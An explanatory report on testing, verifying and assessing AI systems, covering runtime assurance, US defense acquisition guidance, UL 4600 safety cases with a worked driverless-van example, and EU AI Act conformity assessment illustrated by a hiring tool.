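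Engineers can make the problem smaller by limiting the conditions in which a system may operate. They can also enforce limits while it is running, a technique called runtime assurance. A monitor checks whether the learned model is reliable for the current input and, if not, switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative. Testers can then verify, without fully specifying the learned model's correct behaviour, that the switch happens in time and that the alternative performs adequately. But they also have to verify the monitor, and the model, monitor and alternative may together behave in ways that none of them would alone.

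Users may also operate a system outside its intended limits. The US military designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for stationary targets such as buildings, and operators later found ways to use it against moving vehicles. Evidence about the original use would not have covered the new one. An autonomous system may adapt less well to such a change because no human operator is continuously making adjustments.

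*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes connecting each broad requirement to a metric and each metric to a test. The accompanying software, VNVSPEC, records these links and collects the test results. In one example, a service must not return a diagnosis when image quality is outside its operating conditions. This becomes a requirement to reject images whose blur score exceeds 0.35, and the test checks whether the service rejects every image in a blurred set. If evidence is missing or inconclusive, the requirement stays open by default.

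The chain makes it easy to see what someone has tested and why, but it does not ensure that each step is correct. For example, a program that rejected every image, sharp or blurred, would pass this test. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that "a precise, verifiable requirement can still be the wrong requirement", and that full validation still needs people.

Their evidence is also limited because they evaluated the software only on itself, using its own 36 requirements and 449 tests. To test the quality checker, they inserted faults into the requirements. It detected all 36 added escape clauses, such as "where possible", but only 17 of 36 vague terms and none of the 36 second conditions added to requirements. The experiment supports using the checker as a first filter, but does not show that other teams would find more faults or prepare for audits faster.

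Formal proof can strengthen one link in such a chain. Arief and colleagues describe how the CROWN method could prove that the blur score of each image in a chosen set stays above 0.35 when every pixel changes by up to 8 levels on a scale of 255. The proof would cover all of these changes, including those a test doesn't try. If CROWN fails to produce a proof, the result is inconclusive because its calculated bounds may be too loose. A successful proof covers only the blur score under small changes to those images. NIST's warning that formal verification is generally out of reach for large models concerns much broader properties.

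The critics are therefore right about a system's behaviour as a whole, but they would be wrong to say that engineers can verify nothing about a learned model. Engineers can verify the chemical detector's response time and fallback, and prove that it tolerates small sensor errors. They must still rely on sampling and judgement to assess whether it recognises chemical attacks, which is where most of the remaining risk lies.

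### Finding the right guidance

A programme office can apply these methods only if its staff know the guidance exists. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. They followed two imaginary programmes through its planning phase. One used AI to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was a conventional flight planner, included to show which problems were specific to AI. For each of five concerns, they rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

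TEVV was the only concern rated "explicit" for the AI programme. The other four (data, cybersecurity, lifecycle management and human oversight) were rated "partial". Even the TEVV rating depended on supplementary guidance from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The core instructions require a test strategy but give less detail on how to set pass marks for a system whose results vary. Lugo and Davis warn that an office unaware of the supplement might test an AI system as if it were ordinary, predictable software.

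These ratings come from one analyst reading policy, so they do not show how real programmes perform. The list of policies behind them, dated November 2025, omits Manual 5000.101 and both developmental guidebooks. The manual requires criteria for retesting, so including it might have improved the rating for lifecycle management, where Lugo and Davis found too little on what should trigger retraining. The omission suggests that a programme office could easily overlook these documents too.

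The policies are changing. In February 2025, the department said a new general instruction on testing was forthcoming, but its September guidebook and Lugo and Davis's list both still relied on the 2020 instruction. The department began using the name Department of War that September, but this did not in itself cancel policies issued under the old name.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave the operational test office with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The office approves exceptions to Manual 5000.101 for the programmes it oversees. With fewer people there to review test plans, the programmes and the military services' own test agencies will probably have to catch more of the poor samples and unsuitable requirements themselves.

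## Having the evidence assessed under UL 4600 and the EU AI Act

Test results alone do not settle whether a system is fit to use. People have to assemble them into a case and judge it. Under UL 4600, the developer of an autonomous product argues that it is safe, and an independent assessor examines the argument. The EU AI Act sets requirements in law, and for many high-risk systems, the company that sells the system also judges whether it meets them.

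### The safety case

The third and current edition of UL 4600, from March 2023, mainly added coverage of autonomous trucks. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

Carmakers already had ISO 26262, which covers hardware and software failures, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that fall short even when nothing has broken. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that both are insufficient for automated driving, partly because learned models behave probabilistically.

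A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A developer might claim that a vehicle stops for pedestrians, offer test results as evidence, and argue that the tests resemble the streets where the vehicle will drive. Under UL 4600, the developer works through long lists of prompts, which are topics the case should address, such as sensors, object tracking and maintenance. The standard does not set a pass mark. The developer assesses its own case first, and then an independent assessor checks whether it is complete and well constructed.

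Validation addresses the claim at the top of the case, while verification addresses the components. The argument has to connect the two levels, and it can fail even when every component passes.

### A claim that fails in service

Suppose a company builds a driverless delivery van and claims that it misses a crossing pedestrian no more than once in a million crossings. Showing this by testing the whole van would take about three million crossings without a miss, so the company estimates the rate from the van's sensors instead. The van has a camera and a laser scanner, and either can trigger the brakes. In street tests, each sensor missed one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian in 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of crossings, or one in a million.

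UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements with thresholds that the developer tracks after release to check whether its claims still hold. The company counts the crossings in which both sensors miss, whether or not anyone is hurt. The claim allows an average of two such crossings in every two million. At that rate, the probability of six or more is below 2%, so the company sets its threshold at six.

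In the first two million crossings, staff count 14 pedestrians missed by both sensors. Each sensor has missed 2,000 pedestrians, or one in 1,000, so the test results were right. The double misses are caused by heavy rain, which impairs both sensors at once. Heavy rain fell during 1% of the crossings, or 20,000, and each sensor missed 2.5% of pedestrians in it. That gives 12.5 expected double misses (20,000 × 0.025 × 0.025), and dry weather adds about one more.

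Both sensors had passed verification, and repeating either test would have given the same result. The mistake was assuming that the sensors fail independently. If the company keeps its vans parked during heavy rain, the expected rate falls to about 0.6 per million, which is within the claim. The company must then rewrite the safety case to exclude heavy rain from the vans' operating conditions.

The indicator has limits too. Staff who reviewed only the van's camera footage might overlook the same pedestrians the camera missed, so they need another source, such as roadside video. And 14 people had already crossed in front of a van that did not detect them.

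### Arguing towards a wanted conclusion

A developer writes its own safety case and wants it to succeed, so critics of the method fear that the developer will look for supporting evidence and leave convenient assumptions, such as the independence of two sensors, unexamined. This has happened in aviation. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An independent review later found that people working on its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

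Philip Koopman, the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher who led the development of UL 4600, told UL that the standard consists of requirements and "safety lessons learned" that inform a safety case. The lessons partly answer the critics. A developer might prefer not to think about causes that could disable both sensors, but a prompt on the subject requires it to write something that an assessor can challenge. Koopman also defended the approach as flexible enough for a fast-changing technology. That is a good reply to people who want fixed tests, but the flexibility also gives a motivated developer more latitude in making its case.

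Koopman's better reply is that a breach of an indicator's threshold is a sign that some claim in the safety case is false, even if no one has crashed. A developer that chose a relevant indicator and an honest threshold cannot explain away 14 double misses with a persuasive paragraph about independence.

The scope clause of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and its prompt lists as incomplete. A developer therefore cannot claim to have finished just because it has answered every prompt. The assessor still has to notice what is missing, which takes expertise and a willingness to report unwelcome findings to the developer.

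### A hiring tool under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Suppose a provider sells a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs so that employers can interview those at the top. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act as amended in July 2026.

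The provider first determines whether the ranking tool is high-risk. Annex III lists recruitment among the high-risk uses, but Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. Software that only converted CVs to a common format might be exempt. The ranking tool is not, because it profiles people by using personal data to evaluate them, and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

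Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the tool's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the tool before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance to suit the intended purpose.

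The provider might require the tool to shortlist at least 90% of qualified applicants, with a gap of no more than five percentage points between men and women. In a test on 500 qualified men and 500 qualified women, the tool shortlists 480 men (96%) and 430 women (86%). It meets the first threshold, with 91% overall, but fails the second, with a gap of ten points. If the provider could set the thresholds after seeing these results, it could allow a gap of 12 points and the tool would pass. Article 9 prevents this by requiring the thresholds to be set before the test, although the provider still chooses them.

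Article 10 requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to reflect the setting where employers will use the tool. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. For example, defining "qualified" as "hired by a manager in the past" would build any prejudice those managers had into the test. The provider may need sensitive personal data to compare results by ethnicity. Article 4a permits their use only under strict conditions, including that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough.

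Article 15 requires the tool to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A robust tool, for example, would not move an applicant down the list because of an unusual font. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a documented quality management system. The system must include procedures for design verification and, listed separately, for examination, testing and validation. The provider then compiles the technical documentation specified in Annex IV, which includes the intended purpose, the metrics and why they are appropriate, and signed and dated test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

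### Who judges the evidence

The provider of the hiring tool assesses the evidence itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the routes for conformity assessment, and recruitment systems must follow the one called internal control. The Act does not let the provider choose the other route, which involves a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a national authority).

Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) reproduces the three steps of internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the legal requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring match the documentation.

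Only providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance by their faces, can choose between internal control and a notified body, and only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications adopted by the Commission. Biometric providers that have not done so must use a notified body, which examines the quality management system and the documentation under Annex VII and can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. The hospital's screening model would probably be assessed under the procedures for medical devices, which would also cover the AI requirements.

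Once the hiring tool passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. The provider must then collect and review information about the tool in use, following a monitoring plan under Article 72. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for such plans.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the provider started selling the tool for ranking nurses, the intended purpose would change and the provider would have to assess the tool again. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications, so monthly retraining does not necessarily require monthly reassessment. This is practical, but it depends heavily on how well the provider predicted the effects of retraining.

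### Validation under another name

The Act defines neither verification nor validation, and it defines "validation data" in the machine-learning sense. Its "testing data" is closer to what an engineer would use for validation, because it is used to confirm a system's expected performance before sale, and Article 3 defines performance as the system's ability "to achieve its intended purpose".

"Intended purpose" therefore covers much of what engineers mean by validation. It includes the specific context and conditions of use, so if a provider names warehouse jobs in Germany, an evaluator can test the tool for that use. But the provider specifies the intended purpose, whereas engineers usually start from what the user needs. A provider could use the instructions to exclude a group of applicants that is hard to assess, and so avoid having to show that the tool works for them. The definition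 limits this by also counting sales materials, so the provider cannot advertise the tool for every job while documenting it for only one.

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, testing must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, which is validation, and that it complies with the Act's requirements, which is verification.

### Whether the requirements capture the harms

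Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act is verification by definition, since Article 3 describes it as demonstrating whether the requirements have been fulfilled. But one of those requirements is to manage risks to people, and a provider cannot honestly verify compliance with it without some validation. It is therefore only partly right to say, as critics often do, that conformity assessment checks a system against legal requirements and leaves open whether those requirements cover the harms that matter.

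The second half applies more strongly to the hiring tool, because the provider identifies the risks, sets the thresholds and judges the results. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Suppose most warehouses in a region buy the same tool. An applicant it misjudges could be rejected by all of them, although no employer had done anything unusual. A provider might attribute this risk to its market share and leave it out.

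Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. They must describe who is affected, what harm could occur and how they would respond. This assessment could catch problems that the provider overlooked, but for hiring tools it is required only of public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. A public hospital using a tool to recruit porters would have to do the assessment, but an ordinary warehouse company using the same tool would not.

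Monitoring after sale is also weaker for hiring than for driving. The van company can find missed pedestrians on video, but an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so the most important errors go unrecorded. The provider can still track complaints and gaps between groups. Regulators can demand its documentation, and bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it through them. Given these checks, the criticism is too strong as a judgement on the whole Act, but most of them operate after applicants have missed out on jobs.

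### Models without an intended purpose

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many different systems. It has no single intended purpose to validate against, so the Act gives its provider different duties. Under Article 53, the provider must document the model and give information about it to the companies that build on it. For the most capable models, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce risks that could spread across the EU.

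Intended use matters again when someone applies the model to a specific task. If the hiring company had built its tool on a language model, it would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to test that system for its intended use, ranking applicants. The model's supplier would have to agree in writing to give the company the necessary information and technical access.

A staffing agency might instead turn another company's general chatbot into a hiring tool, which would make the agency the provider. Under the amended Article 25, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the chatbot's original provider must give the agency documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The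 exception protects companies from uses they never wanted, but it could leave the agency without the information it most needs.

### The position in December 2026

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the hiring tool, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

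Late standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023. Both bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

By October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had completed one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it is now presumed to conform with the quality management duties it covers. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the standard concerns how a company works, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" is too generous. The other standards for high-risk systems,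 including those on risk management and cybersecurity, were still in development.

If the biometric rules applied today, a provider could not rely on harmonised standards for accuracy or data, and without common specifications it would need a notified body to assess its system. For general-purpose models, the Commission has not requested standards. It points providers to a Code of Practice, which does not bring the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards do.

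Because the Act sets no accuracy thresholds, the people who write the standards may decide much of what "appropriate" means in practice, so the process is a matter of public interest. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, called for more openness about how the standards are developed in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

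### How far an outside finding should reach

An employer that distrusts the provider's self-assessment could commission an outside one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that an outside assessor's finding should apply only within a stated "evaluation boundary". The boundary records the version, purpose, users, setting and data, along with anything the assessor left out. In their example, the same model might need independent evaluation for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

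A finding about version 3 of the tool when it ranks warehouse applicants in Germany would therefore not automatically cover version 4, or the ranking of nurses in Spain. It also would not justify a general claim that the provider's products are fair. Kalkar and colleagues call findings "evidence, not verdicts" and leave regulators, courts and buyers to decide what follows from them. They would also let an assessor report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a provider could not pass by withholding data.

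How assessors are paid is a further problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked a rating. The same concern applies when a developer selects and pays its UL 4600 assessor. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the assessor. They work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, a field that would grow under their plan, and they acknowledge that many of the bodies the plan needs do not exist. California passed a law in September 2026 to designate independent verification organisations, but the law does not oblige anyone to use them.

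Narrow findings reflect the evidence more accurately, but they are also more expensive because every new employer could need its own evaluation. An employer could reduce the cost by reusing results that are unlikely to depend on the setting, such as whether an unusual font changes a ranking. It would then repeat only the comparison of qualified men and women, using its own applicants.
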